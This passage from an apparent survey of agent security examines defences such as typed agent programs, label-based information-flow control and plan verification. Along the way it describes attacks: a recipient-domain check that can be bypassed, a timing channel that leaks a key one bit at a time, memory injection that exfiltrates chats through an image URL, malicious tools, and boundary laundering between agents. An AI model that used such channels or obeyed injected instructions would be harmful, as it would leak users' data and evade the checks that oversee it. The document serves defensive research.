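The gate guarantees only that no call outside the written policy runs, so it does not catch mistakes made by the model that writes the policy. One of Conseca's sample rules is meant to restrict recipients to addresses at work.com. As printed, it searches for "@work.com" anywhere in the address, so the gate would also accept eve@work.com.evil.net.

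Attackers cannot cause such mistakes if the policy writer reads only text that attackers do not control. File names are a weak point because Conseca and CapScope both show them to the model, and an outsider may be able to choose one. Bouras and colleagues did not test attacks through file names.

Mellafe Zuvic takes the strictest position, that no part of a policy may come from a model's output, even during drafting. This removes the risk that a model writing the policy is misled. But if a gate accepts only accounts on an operator's list, the agent cannot pay a new supplier until someone adds the account, even if the user has just asked it to.

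## Typed interfaces and type-checked agent programs

A permission gate checks each call when the agent makes it. Some agents instead write several calls as a short program, so a compiler can check all of them before any runs. The check can guarantee only properties that the types express, and in most tool interfaces the types describe just the form of the data.

### Form, origin and effect

The interface of a tool that pays bills usually includes a JSON schema, a machine-readable description of the tool's arguments. The schema might require the account to be text in the format of a bank account number and the amount to be a positive number. Code can then use the schema to reject a call with no amount, but not a payment to an attacker's account, because that account number is also in the right format.

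Many agent programs check less of a model's output than a schema could. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of how agent programs constrain their calls to language models, gives the example of TradingAgents. TradingAgents prompts a model for at most eight market indicators with exact names, but its code checks only that the reply contains a tool call. A schema could enforce both the limit and the names.

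An abstract type can show where a value came from. Suppose a programmer defines a type `KnownAccount` and hides the code that creates its values inside a library, so that the only way to get one is to call a function that looks up a person in the user's address book. If the payment tool accepts only a `KnownAccount`, a program that passes it an account number copied from an email does not compile.

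An effect type limits how a program may interact with the outside world, such as by writing a file or sending a payment. These interactions are called effects, and in languages such as Haskell a program's type has to include them. If the agent must supply a program whose type allows only reading mail, a payment anywhere in that program is a type error, whoever the recipient is.

| Interface | What the check establishes | A bad payment that still passes |
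|---|---|---|
| JSON schema | The account and amount have the right form | One to the attacker's account |
| Abstract type | The account came from the address book | One to the wrong person in the address book |
| Effect type | The program performs only permitted kinds of action | Any payment, if the type permits payments |

A program can pass all three checks and still be wrong. If the user asks the agent to pay Anna $40, a program that pays her $400 will pass because the account is genuine, the amount is a positive number and the type permits payments. A type describes a set of acceptable values, but the correct value depends on the user's request, which is written only in English.

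*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between an action's shape and its authority. Ordinary types govern only the shape, but the same group, at EPFL in Switzerland, has built two systems whose types also govern authority.

### A wrapper that accepts only harmless functions

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents the first of these systems, TACIT, which is designed mainly to protect secrets. The planner writes its actions as short Scala 3 programs and sends them to a server, which compiles each program and runs it only if it passes the type check. Existing agents such as Claude Code can connect to the server without modification.

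TACIT uses object capabilities, such as an object that gives access to one directory. Scala's compiler tracks which capabilities each value holds, and records them in the value's type as a capture set. A function that writes a string to the file `f` has the type

`String ->{f} Unit`

where `Unit` means that it returns nothing useful. A function of type `String -> Unit` has an empty capture set, so it can compute but cannot write, send or print anything. Such a function is called pure. The compiler accepts a pure function where the type allows one that holds `f`, but not the other way round.

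Secret data arrives in a wrapper called `Classified`. A program cannot take the data out. It can only pass a pure function to the wrapper's `map` method, which applies the function to the data and wraps the result.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of a confidential contract. The planner might write:

```
val summary = requestFileSystem("/data") {
  val contract = readClassified("/data/secret/contract.txt")
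  chat("Summarise this contract", contract)
}
println(summary)
```

This program compiles, and it runs as follows:

1. `requestFileSystem` creates a capability for the `/data` directory, which is valid only inside the braces.
2. `readClassified` returns the contract in its wrapper.
3. `chat` passes the contract to a second language model and returns that model's summary, also in a wrapper.
4. The summary leaves the braces. The compiler allows this because the summary holds no capability. It would have rejected a program that tried to return the file itself, since that would keep the directory capability alive.
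5. `println` sends the summary to two places. The user's terminal shows the text, and the planner receives only `Classified(****)`.

Now suppose an injection persuades the planner to read out a key:

```
val key = readClassified("/data/secret/github.txt")
key.map { k => println(k) }
```

Printing requires a capability, so the function in braces has that capability in its capture set, but `map` accepts only functions with an empty capture set. The compiler reports a type mismatch, and the server runs none of the program. The error message describes only the code the planner wrote. Moving the `println` outside `map` would make the program compile, but it would print the redacted form.

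### The second model and the second channel

Odersky and colleagues assume that the planner may cooperate fully with an attacker. The planner typically runs on another company's servers, so no secret may enter its conversation. But a pure function written by the planner cannot summarise a contract on its own, so TACIT has the second model. That model runs locally and has no tools, and the operator trusts it with secrets.

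It resembles the quarantined model in FIDES and CaMeL, which keeps hostile text away from the planner, but its purpose is to keep secrets away from the planner. In practice the wrapper does both for wrapped data. An instruction hidden in the contract can falsify the summary but never reaches the planner.

The compiler can verify that `chat` receives no capabilities. The operator has to ensure that the model behind `chat` retains no information from one document when it processes the next, because the compiler cannot verify this.

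Wrapped values persist between requests. If the user next asks how long the summary is, the planner can write `summary.map(_.length)` and print the result, which is visible to the user but not to the planner. Code inside `map` can branch on the length, for example to have the second model shorten a long summary, but the planner cannot use the length to choose its next action. TACIT therefore has the same difficulty with data-dependent tasks as any planner that cannot read the contents of its variables.

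Scala also has features that bypass its types, such as unchecked type conversions. TACIT compiles the planner's code in a "safe mode" that forbids them. A program could also leak a secret by deliberately crashing with the secret in the error message, so TACIT catches such errors and turns them into ordinary values, which it can wrap like any other.

### How TACIT performed

Odersky and colleagues tested the wrapper on a small software project with a directory of API keys, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 legitimate tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, and added 11 requests in which the user asked for secrets directly or posed as someone entitled to them. Each model ran the resulting 131 trials twice, once with the wrapper and once with the secrets as plain text. A trial counted as a leak if any secret appeared in the agent's output.

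| Model and kind of trial | Leaks with the wrapper | Leaks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 120 injections | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 11 malicious requests | 0 | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.5, 120 injections | 0 | 3 |
| MiniMax M2.5, 11 malicious requests | 0 | 8 |

Without the wrapper, 98.5% of Sonnet's trials and 91.6% of MiniMax's were free of leaks. Most of the difference comes from the malicious requests. Only 3 of 240 injections worked even against plain text, so the test is weak evidence of how well the wrapper handles strong injections. The better reason to expect no leaks is that the compiler rejects programs that would cause them, but none of these attacks targeted the compiler or the library.

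The wrapper did not make the agents less useful. Sonnet completed 99.2% of the legitimate tasks with it and 83.3% without it, while MiniMax completed 90.0% with it and 88.3% without it. Odersky and colleagues suggest that Sonnet's lower score without the wrapper may be an artifact of the test, because Sonnet often ran out of time or turns and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

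They also measured whether writing typed Scala makes an agent worse at ordinary work. They used τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, and SWE-bench Lite, which consists of 300 real software bugs from GitHub. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary tool calls | Typed Scala |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, airline | 43.8 | 45.2 |
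| gpt-oss-120b, retail | 53.3 | 57.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5, airline | 58.4 | 61.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5, retail | 75.1 | 77.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, airline | 57.8 | 58.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, retail | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5, SWE-bench Lite | 43.3 | 41.7 |

Typed Scala did slightly better on customer-service tasks and slightly worse on software faults. At most 7.9% of the customer-service programs failed to compile at first, and the models usually fixed them in one or two attempts. These results are good evidence that models can write typed programs in a less common language. They are weaker evidence about capability tracking, because the customer-service tools have signatures that include no capabilities.

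On AgentDojo, TACIT stopped all but one of 1,926 attacks across two models. In the attack that succeeded, the attacker planted a recommendation for another hotel in reviews that the agent quoted to the user. Odersky and colleagues describe the number of completed tasks as comparable to CaMeL's, but with o4-mini, TACIT completed 52.9% of the workspace tasks, compared with 81.4% for CaMeL. TACIT did much better on the travel tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, completing 64.3% to CaMeL's 1.4%.

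The AgentDojo version may also enforce less than the main design. Its tools for sending money and email require no capability in their signatures, and according to the planner's instructions, side effects inside `map` happen immediately. If the compiler treats those tools as pure, code inside `map` can send wrapped text to anyone. The AgentDojo result would then depend much more on keeping hostile text away from the planner than on the rule about pure functions.

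### What a successful type check leaves open

The guarantee depends on the compiler, the software that runs the compiled code, and TACIT's library of about 1,000 lines. A library author can exempt a module from safe mode but then has to verify it by other means. Researchers have machine-checked proofs for the core of Scala's capture checking, which is still experimental. Odersky and colleagues note that showing safe mode delivers what they promise would require a further proof.

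The type checker does not check what external commands do. TACIT lets a program run only commands on a list, and Odersky and colleagues give the build tool `sbt` as an example of a safe entry. But `sbt` executes code from the project's build file, so an agent that is allowed to edit that file and run `sbt` can run almost anything. For this reason, they recommend a sandbox as a second layer.

Pure functions can also leak through timing. A hostile planner could write a function that loops for a minute if the first bit of a key is 1 and returns immediately if it is 0. The function compiles because it holds no capability, and whoever operates the planner can learn the bit by timing the reply. Odersky and colleagues exclude timing from their guarantee and describe the possible leak as a single bit, but a planner that repeated this for each bit could read a 128-bit key in 128 calls.

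Text outside the wrapper can still influence the planner. If an ordinary README file contains an injection, the planner may write a program that type-checks but deletes a file in a directory it has permission to change.

### A bibliography that cannot contain invented entries

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) extends type checking from the planner's code to the program around it. Its system, ELBA, is a Haskell library. A developer writes the whole application in Haskell and calls the function `agent` wherever a language model should take over. The surrounding code determines the type the result must have. The model writes a program, and the compiler checks it against that type. ELBA runs the program if it passes and otherwise returns the error to the model for another attempt.

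The main example is an agent that compiles bibliographies. The developer wants every entry in the output file to come from DBLP, a database of computer-science publications. If the agent can run arbitrary code, it can invent an entry and write it with the standard file function. The developer could instead offer a single tool that fetches an entry and appends it to the file. This prevents invented entries, but the model can no longer sort entries with code, so it has to read through them itself to find the earliest paper on a topic.

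ELBA's version uses three library functions, whose types are roughly these:

```
dblpSearch      :: String -> BibIO [DOI]
dblpFetchBib    :: DOI -> BibIO (Trusted Bib)
appendToBibFile :: Trusted Bib -> BibIO ()
```

A DOI identifies a publication. Only the library can create values of the abstract type `Trusted`, so every `Trusted Bib` is a genuine DBLP record. The effect type `BibIO` covers only these three operations. The agent must supply a program of type `BibIO ()`. The program may use any code to sort, filter and compare entries, but it does not compile if it calls Haskell's own `writeFile`, which has the broader effect type `IO`.

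In 100 bibliography tasks, none of ELBA's 925 citations were false, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with web search. The types do not ensure that citations are relevant, so an agent that filled a bibliography on cryptography with genuine papers about databases would pass the check.

### Agents inside agents

A model that writes its whole program at once cannot adapt it to the results. ELBA addresses this by letting the program call `agent` again. For example, the bibliography agent might search for "differential privacy", fetch the first result, and pass it to a sub-agent that decides whether to refine the search or write the file. A chain of such calls does the same job as the ordinary agent loop.

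The sub-agent inherits its parent's restrictions because it is called inside a `BibIO` program, where its own program must also have a `BibIO` type. The parent can impose a narrower type, such as one with no effects, but not a broader one, because a call that returned an `IO` program would make the parent's program fail type checking.

Zhou and colleagues prove that whatever Haskell's types guarantee for ordinary programs also holds for programs with agent calls. The proof replaces each call with an ordinary function that prompts the model for code, checks the code's type and runs it. The generated code may contain further agent calls, so the proof repeats the replacement up to a fixed nesting depth. The result is an ordinary Haskell program with the same visible actions as the original, so the existing guarantees apply to it.

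The proof assumes the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. This assumption matters only for guarantees that compare runs, such as noninterference. When a guarantee needs determinism, Zhou and colleagues suggest storing the model's answers and reusing them.

In *LACUNA*, Zhao and colleagues describe a similar design in Scala. The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of generated code as a whole. In their example, a model writes code that subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where a number is required. An ordinary Python program would change the balance before it failed, but *LACUNA*'s compiler rejects the code before it runs, so the balance stays the same. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of research questions, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the generated code this way. The check cannot undo changes a program has already made if it later fails for another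 reason, such as a server going down.

### Reusing an existing information-flow library

`BibIO` restricts which actions the agent takes but doesn't record who influenced them. ELBA tracks that influence with LIO, a Haskell library it uses unmodified. LIO keeps a single label that rises to cover everything a computation has read. The agent's program must have LIO's effect type, so it can reach the outside world only through functions that check labels.

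The compiler cannot determine which calls LIO will refuse, because labels depend on what the program reads. A well-typed program can therefore still halt partway through, whereas a program that violates `BibIO` or TACIT's wrapper is rejected before it runs.

An agent can keep its own label low by having a sub-agent read data in a separate LIO context. Suppose the agent needs to send a colleague a message based on a web page. The sub-agent reads the page, writes the message and returns it in a sealed, labeled container. The outer agent passes the container to the messaging tool without opening it, and the tool checks the recipient and the label. Unlike Willison's quarantined model, ELBA's sub-agent keeps its tools after reading the page, but LIO blocks any calls that the sub-agent's new label forbids.

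Unlike designs that fix the plan before reading data, ELBA can write new code after reading it. In CaMeL, an attacker's web page cannot add a tool call because the planner finished its program before the page arrived. The page may influence new code in ELBA, so the label checks have to stop any harm that code could do. This flexibility helps on tasks whose later steps depend on earlier results, and ELBA completed more of AgentDojo's Slack tasks than CaMeL did. But its extra model calls made it about three times as slow. Nobody can inspect ELBA's whole plan in advance either, because the agent writes parts of it only after reading data.

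### Verifying a whole plan

When the plan exists in advance, ordinary software can examine every path through it. *Guardians of the Agents* (Meijer, 2025) proposes that agents generate a plan and execute it only after it has been verified. The plan is a structured list of tool calls that refers to data by name, such as `emails_fetched`. A policy names a source, a destination and a condition. For example, it might forbid any flow from the mailbox to the body of an email addressed outside the company. Existing tools for finding security faults in software can then search the plan for such a flow.

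Verifying the plan also catches some attacks that fixing the plan alone does not, such as tool poisoning. If a poisoned tool description leads the planner to add an email to an outsider, the verifier finds the forbidden flow and rejects the plan before any tool runs.

The verifier can only be as good as the specification it checks. In Meijer's example, a user asks an agent to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, and the planner writes a single call that deletes `*.txt`, meaning every text file. The obvious specification is that both files should be gone afterwards:

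foo.txt ∉ files and bar.txt ∉ files

The plan to delete `*.txt` satisfies the specification for the user's task because the specification lacks a frame condition, which would require everything else to stay as it was. Meijer adds a frame condition to the deletion tool, so that files outside the pattern remain untouched, but the plan still satisfies the task's specification. The task needs its own condition that every file survives except the two the user wanted deleted, which the plan would violate. The proposal includes no experiment, so it doesn't show how often people or models would write such conditions correctly.

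CaMeLoT, the extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, applies the idea to CaMeL's plans and can check the order of events as well. It uses temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. AG φ means that φ holds at every step of every possible run, and AF φ means that φ eventually holds in every run. One policy for Slack is

AG(send_direct_message ⇒ recipient_trusted).

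Take the three-call plan shown earlier for CaMeL, which sends Bob a reminder at an address found in a channel's messages:

1. CaMeLoT turns the plan into a finite-state machine, a diagram with one state for each of the three calls plus a start and an end.
2. It marks the address as tainted.
3. A model checker, a program that searches all paths through such a diagram, finds that the third call sends a message to a tainted recipient.
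4. It returns the offending path. CaMeLoT translates the path into plain language and asks the planner to repair the plan, up to a set number of times.

No tool has run at this point. CaMeLoT treats both branches of a condition, and any number of loop repetitions, as possible, so it may reject a plan whose dangerous branch could never run.

Temporal logic can also require that something does happen. In a scenario about a company's security team, one rule states that whoever opens an incident ticket must later resolve or escalate it:

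AG(create_ticket ⇒ AF(resolve ∨ escalate)).

CaMeL cannot naturally express a rule that requires a call, because a call that never happens triggers no check. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe variants of a security plan, each of which broke a different rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They expected this result because they had chosen rules that go beyond CaMeL. CaMeLoT's check establishes only that the plan contains the required call, so the ticket stays open if the ticket system is down when the agent makes the call.

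Some facts are unavailable before the plan runs, such as who may read a document the agent has not yet opened. CaMeLoT can fully express 22 of CaMeL's 28 integrity policies for AgentDojo and leaves the rest to CaMeL's run-time checks. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the planner, 22 of the 97 tasks failed under both systems because the plan did not do what the user wanted. The two systems agreed on 59 of the other 75. CaMeLoT blocked seven plans that CaMeL allowed and allowed nine that CaMeL blocked. Allowing those nine does not weaken security because CaMeL still checks them later.

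The tasks that failed under both systems broke no security policy, and fixed policies cannot catch a plan that is safe but wrong. CaMeLoT therefore has an optional step in which a language model derives rules from the user's request. For example, when a user asks the agent to check recent transactions and change the password if any look suspicious, the rule requires that a password change remain possible after the check. The model chooses from ten fixed rule forms, and ordinary code produces the formula. The model identified exactly the required actions in 85 of the 97 tasks. In the other 12, a wrong rule could block a correct plan or approve an incomplete one.

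Plans in these experiments are short. The safe plan for the security team, for example, has eight tool calls. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, found no study that applied model checking to realistic long tasks such as software repairs, where a plan may have hundreds of actions.

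## What the guarantees assume about the surrounding system

CaMeLoT can prove that a plan never sends a message to a tainted address, but only if someone has marked the address as tainted. The proofs assume these labels are correct, just as TACIT assumes its compiler is correct. In a working product, developers have to supply the labels for tools they did not write, notes the agent saved earlier and messages from other agents.

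### Who assigns the labels

In FIDES, each tool labels the data it returns, so whoever builds or configures the tool decides what counts as trusted. Microsoft and GitHub added labels to GitHub's MCP server, which gives agents access to code repositories. The server labels files and issues from public repositories "public" and "untrusted", and those from private repositories "private" and "trusted".

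This rule is easy to apply, but a repository's visibility is only a rough guide to who wrote the text in it. If an employee pastes a customer's bug report into a private repository, the server labels the customer's words "trusted". The sample code in Microsoft's announcement of FIDES for its Agent Framework labels every issue "untrusted", even in a private repository, because the developer does not control who writes issues. After reading the pasted report, an agent could still change files under the server's labels, but not under the sample code's.

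Many documents mix text from several authors. In the sample code, one label covers an issue's title, body and author name together. Microsoft's label format for MCP can label each field of a structured result separately, so a list of ten emails can have ten labels, but it cannot label parts of a single field. If a web page arrives as one string containing an article and reader comments, any commenter may have influenced that string, so the safe label is "untrusted". A colleague's email that quotes a stranger has the same problem, and a tool that looked only at the sender would label it "trusted".

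An overly restrictive label makes the agent less useful, but an overly permissive one can expose data, because the theorems guarantee only that data is handled according to its label. Suppose a tool labels salaries "public". The program correctly gives a summary of those salaries the same label, and the monitor lets the agent post it on a website. No later check can catch the mistake, because every check relies on that label.

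Developers also forget to add labels. According to Microsoft's announcement, a tool without a label counts as trusted and public, which is even less restrictive than the documentation's default of untrusted and public. The documentation may reflect a later change, since Microsoft asked developers in the announcement whether they wanted a stricter default.

Most existing MCP servers provide no labels. Microsoft has released a gateway that adds them, but someone still has to write a labelling function and choose a policy for each tool. The alternative is to infer labels, for example by treating results as private if the tool requires a login, and as untrusted if the server describes the tool as reaching the open internet. The second inference depends on the server describing its tools accurately.

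### Leaving a label open until a check needs it

A developer could give every unlabelled result the most restrictive label, but the agent could then do very little after using such a tool. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, adapt an idea from gradual typing, which lets programmers add types to a program a piece at a time. Their monitor handles an unlabelled tool like this:

1. The tool returns data, and the monitor records its label as unknown. "Unknown" is not a level between trusted and untrusted.
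2. The conversation's label now has two parts, the join of all the known labels and a list of unresolved sources. The agent can continue reading and computing.
3. The agent requests a call whose policy depends on the missing information, such as an email to someone outside the company. The monitor looks for a cast, which is trusted code that a developer has registered to label data from that source.
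4. The cast returns a label, which cannot be more permissive than a ceiling the developer set in advance. If no cast applies or the cast fails, the monitor refuses the call.

Kravchenko and colleagues prove that any check passed this way would also have passed if the developer had labelled every tool from the start. The proof assumes that each cast returns a label at least as restrictive as the correct one. The developer therefore has to trust the casts instead of the missing labels. This is an improvement mainly because of the ceiling. If the ceiling is "untrusted", a web page cannot become trusted even if it fools a classifier used as the cast.

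APPA also covers tools that read and send data in a single call. One test tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it. A monitor that checks only the conversation's current label would allow the call, because the agent has not read anything confidential yet. APPA first adds the label that the tool's developer declared for its output, and then checks the recipient. It also checks the actual result before showing it to the model, but if the declared label was wrong, this second check comes too late to stop the email.

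When APPA blocks a call, it reports what would make the call acceptable. The options include completing a required earlier step, getting approval for that exact call, and reading the untrusted data in a disposable copy of the conversation. The copy returns only fields in a fixed form, such as a ticket number and a severity level. As with FIDES's typed answers, an attacker can still make the values in these fields false.

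On 20 simulated company workflows, each repeated with three models and two prompt styles, APPA completed 535 of 600 runs, and no attack succeeded. With GPT-5.6 Luna, APPA's utility fell to 35.0% without the suggested remedies and to 56.5% without the disposable copies. Kravchenko and colleagues also tested two agents built with Microsoft's FIDES features, which completed 36% to 46% of the tasks and let attacks through in 26% to 35% of runs. The policies written for those agents lacked several rules that the benchmark tests, such as the required order of steps, so the comparison is weak evidence about FIDES itself. None of these figures measures how often a cast assigns the wrong label.

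### Hidden behaviour in tools

Correct labels on a tool's results do not stop the tool itself from leaking data. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes a weather tool that returns a forecast, as described, but also reads a credentials file and sends it to an outside server. A monitor sees only a harmless call containing a city name. The paper cites earlier studies that found mismatches between description and code in 10% to 13% of cases.

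Some leaks appear only when an agent combines tools that look safe on their own. In another of their examples, a news tool saves its secret access token in a dictionary that all the tools share. A second tool sends the whole dictionary to a server that stores the user's preferences and doesn't need the token.

ACaM looks for such paths in an agent's source code before deployment:

1. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, finds the tools and the channels they use, such as files, network connections and shared variables.
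2. Each channel gets a starting label of public, internal or secret. A language model may raise this label but not lower it.
3. The analysis follows the labels through the code. Since the token is secret, the shared dictionary becomes secret too.
4. A language model answers questions that the code's structure cannot settle, such as whether a condition tests for administrator rights. It cannot overrule anything the static analysis has established.
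5. The program combines the findings for all the tools and searches for paths from secrets to outside servers, or from untrusted input to code that the agent executes.

ACaM identified the abilities of 24 hand-annotated agents with an average F1 score of 0.983. Static analysis alone scored 0.934, and language models averaged 0.814 even when the best of 12 set-ups was chosen for each agent. The language models usually found the secret and the place where it left the agent, but often missed steps in between.

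Santra and colleagues then analysed 43 public agents without altering them. They found 123 paths that could expose credentials or let an attacker run code, and confirmed by hand that each path existed. A language model confirmed about 1,800 less severe paths, but 1,692 of these were routes for indirect prompt injection, which exist in almost any agent that reads outside text. The ten working attacks they built against nine of the agents are more persuasive. Two of these attacks run the attacker's code when the agent loads a tampered file at startup, before the model makes any decision, though both require write access to that file.

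ACaM needs the tool's Python source code, so it cannot analyse a remote server whose code is unavailable. It also assumes that the tool's author has not written the code to evade analysis, so it is better suited to finding mistakes and careless designs than to catching a determined malicious supplier. Santra and colleagues suggest using its output to write the policies that run-time monitors need, but they have not built this.

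Hiding tool descriptions from the planner is another way to reduce trust in them. In one mode of *SPA*, a model sees only the user's request and invents the tools it would need. The planner writes a plan with these imaginary tools, and the program then matches them to installed ones. A poisoned description therefore cannot influence the plan. But about three quarters of the runs failed because the program found no match, and the agent completed only 14.1% of AgentDojo's tasks even without label checks.

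### Data that outlasts a request

An attack stored in an agent's memory can take effect later. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a real case in which a malicious website or document planted instructions in the memory of ChatGPT's macOS app. The app then sent the user's subsequent conversations to the attacker's server by hiding them in the address of an invisible image.

*SPA* gives a milder example. A user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and keep its details, and on Tuesday to pay the invoice. A forged invoice could contain instructions that Tuesday's planner reads, or just a false account number that a correct plan passes to the payment tool.

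SPA blocks both routes by storing each result in three parts: the value, its label and a description. The description records the form of the data, what it represents and which request produced it. Monday's planner wrote the description before any tool ran, so the invoice could not influence its wording. Tuesday's planner receives the description but not the value or the label, and writes a plan that retrieves the account number and sends a payment to that account. Before running anything, SPA restores the original label and checks the whole plan. The account number is still untrusted, so if the payment tool requires trusted input, SPA rejects the plan.

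SPA does not let the planner revise a rejected plan, so the planner cannot keep adjusting an unsafe plan until the checker accepts it. This also closes the retry channel that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL. Unlike CaMeL, SPA checks both branches of every condition under the condition's label. The drawback is that SPA would reject the payment even if the invoice were genuine.

To test reuse across requests, the researchers split each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks into two to five successive requests. The planner and the quarantined model were both GPT-5.4-nano.

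| Version of SPA | Tasks completed, single request | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, several requests | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without label checks | 53.0% | 0.4% | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| With label checks | 29.0% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Label checks made the agent much less useful and could improve its security only slightly, because few attacks succeeded without them. Even when the researchers showed stored values to later planners, the attack success rate was only 0.6%. They acknowledge that AgentDojo's attacks barely test delayed injection, since none targets a later request. Two of the attacks counted as successes against the version with label checks came from runs in which SPA had already rejected the plan.

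The test is better evidence that an agent can find stored results without reading them. When an earlier request had stored a usable result, the later plan retrieved it 89.9% of the time with label checks and 95.4% without them. Most of the lost tasks involved sending untrusted tool output to a tool that required trusted input. *SPA* proposes recovering some of them with labels for individual fields, separate requirements for each argument, and limited endorsement.

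### Agents that instruct other agents

The simulated agent networks described earlier assumed that labels pass correctly from one agent to the next. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's separation fails when labels are not passed correctly. They built a system of three CaMeL-protected agents, in which an orchestrator instructed one agent that queried a database and another that sent notifications. The user asked the system to send a summary of all job applicants to Julie on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

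The database agent and the orchestrator worked as intended, because neither planner saw the records. The orchestrator had its quarantined model write the summary and inserted it into a message that began "Send this summary to Julie". The notification agent treated the whole message as a request from its user. Its planner read the attacker's instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

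Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that a system of two or more such agents lacks control-flow integrity if any tool returns untrusted data and the agents can use one tool's result in a call to another tool. In their proof, if the agent that reads the data can call another agent, it may include the data in its instructions to that agent. Otherwise, it returns the data to the agent that called it, which may include the data in its next instruction.

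Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each message between agents into two parts, an instruction and data. The receiving planner reads the instruction as text, and the interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The data travels separately as named variables with labels attached. The receiving planner can use these variables in its program but cannot see their contents. For example, the orchestrator would write "Send the provided text to Julie" and pass the summary as a variable.

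To test this, the researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents and ran 949 attacks against each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded against the separately protected agents used boundary laundering. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2 points, but by less than 1 point with the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

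The experiments used no policies on tool arguments, so they tested only whether attackers could add or change actions. An attacker could still corrupt the summary or steer an agent between branches already in its program. Peters-Gill and colleagues also use CaMeL's interpreter, which misses some implicit flows and so may occasionally accept an instruction that untrusted data has influenced. The design assumes that each agent takes orders from exactly one other. Agents that share a memory or exchange messages as equals would need further rules.

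### Records about other people

An outsider can also get private information by asking for it. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) consider Jane's agent, which can read about Mark's mental-health diagnosis. Mark's former wife, Emily, wants the details. In one attack, she shares a document with a blank section and asks Jane to add her notes. In another, she lists true and false statements about Mark and asks Jane's agent to delete the false ones. The agent writes nothing private, but Emily can infer that the remaining statements are true.

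A common defence is to put consent rules in the agent's prompt. One elaborate set of rules still let through 52.2% of the private items in the first attack and 75.6% in the second, because the model did not recognise the tasks as requests for information.

Shim and colleagues' system, FlowSeal, labels individual records with an owner and a list of people who may receive them. Code outside the agent scans everything the agent reads for registered records and intercepts everything the agent tries to write or share. Content may go to recipients the owner trusts but not to those the owner has blocked. For anyone else, a separate language model compares the outgoing text with the private records and outputs "safe" or "blocked".

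FlowSeal reduced the leaks to 0.5% and 2.3%. Its confidentiality theorem excludes cases in which the checking model wrongly outputs "safe", so it guarantees only that the check happens. The model has a narrow task and does not receive Emily's messages, but she can still influence the text it checks. When the researchers replaced the model with a rule that approved everything, leaks in the first attack rose to 24.9%.

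FlowSeal completed 72.4% of legitimate tasks, close to the 75.9% of the best prompt-based defence, but none of those tasks required private information. In a separate test where the owner was willing to consent to sharing, FlowSeal delivered only 32.7% of the requested items, compared with 61% to 86% for the prompt-based defences. Its agent asked for consent less often than theirs did.

In the FIDES algorithm that Costa and colleagues give, ordinary code checks the labels before each tool call, and Kravchenko and colleagues describe it the same way. Shim and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that FIDES leaves all policy enforcement to the language model, which is their reason for saying it would be vulnerable to their attacks. They did not run FIDES in their tests. If the diagnosis had the right list of readers, the permitted-readers rule would stop an agent that had read the diagnosis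 from editing any page Emily can see, including by deleting statements. The rule would also stop the agent from sending her a harmless reply about school holidays, which FlowSeal's checker could allow.

### What Microsoft and GitHub have released

Parts of FIDES are available in software from Microsoft and GitHub, mostly as experiments.

| Software | What it takes from FIDES | Limits |
|---|---|---|
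| Microsoft Agent Framework | Labels, checks before tool calls, variables and a quarantined model | Experimental, and developers must switch it on |
| GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent | One label for the conversation and checks before some tool calls | Experimental, and covers only selected tools from GitHub's MCP server |
| GitHub MCP server | Labels on tool results | Developers must switch it on, and the agent has to enforce the policies |

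Microsoft's Agent Framework comes closest to the research design but simplifies it. It has three fixed confidentiality levels instead of lists of readers, so a developer cannot specify that Marco may read one private report but not another. By default, the framework hides every untrusted result from the planner, whereas FIDES hides a result only if showing it would raise the conversation's label. Microsoft lists constrained decoding as a future direction.

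Copilot CLI is closer to the basic planner with taint tracking. Its policies do not yet cover every tool, so they cannot guarantee that a secret stays inside the agent. An attacker could try to use an injection to send the secret through a tool that has no policy.

Microsoft's gateway supports lists of readers and more detailed policies, including the Teams policy described earlier. Microsoft intends to propose adding labels and policies to MCP, so that tool makers could supply them with their tools. Until tool makers do, each developer has to label other people's tools by hand or rely on inferred labels.

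## Test results for security and usefulness

An attack on an agent can fail because the model ignores it, because the agent settled on its plan before reading the attack, or because a label check refuses the resulting call. AgentDojo's scoring code counts all of these the same way. Only a refusal by the check is evidence about information-flow control, so readers need to know why the attacks failed before treating a high score as support for any of these designs.

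### A banking agent with its checks always on

Garby and colleagues tested Randori, an agent written in LLMbda, on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks make 144 pairs. They ran every pair three times with each of three models, for a total of 1,296 attacked runs. Randori resisted the attack in all but two. They also reran CaMeL with two of the models, with and without its policies.

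The figures after ± in the table give 95% confidence intervals. The last two columns separate the attacks by whether the agent's plan could contain the calls the attacker needs.

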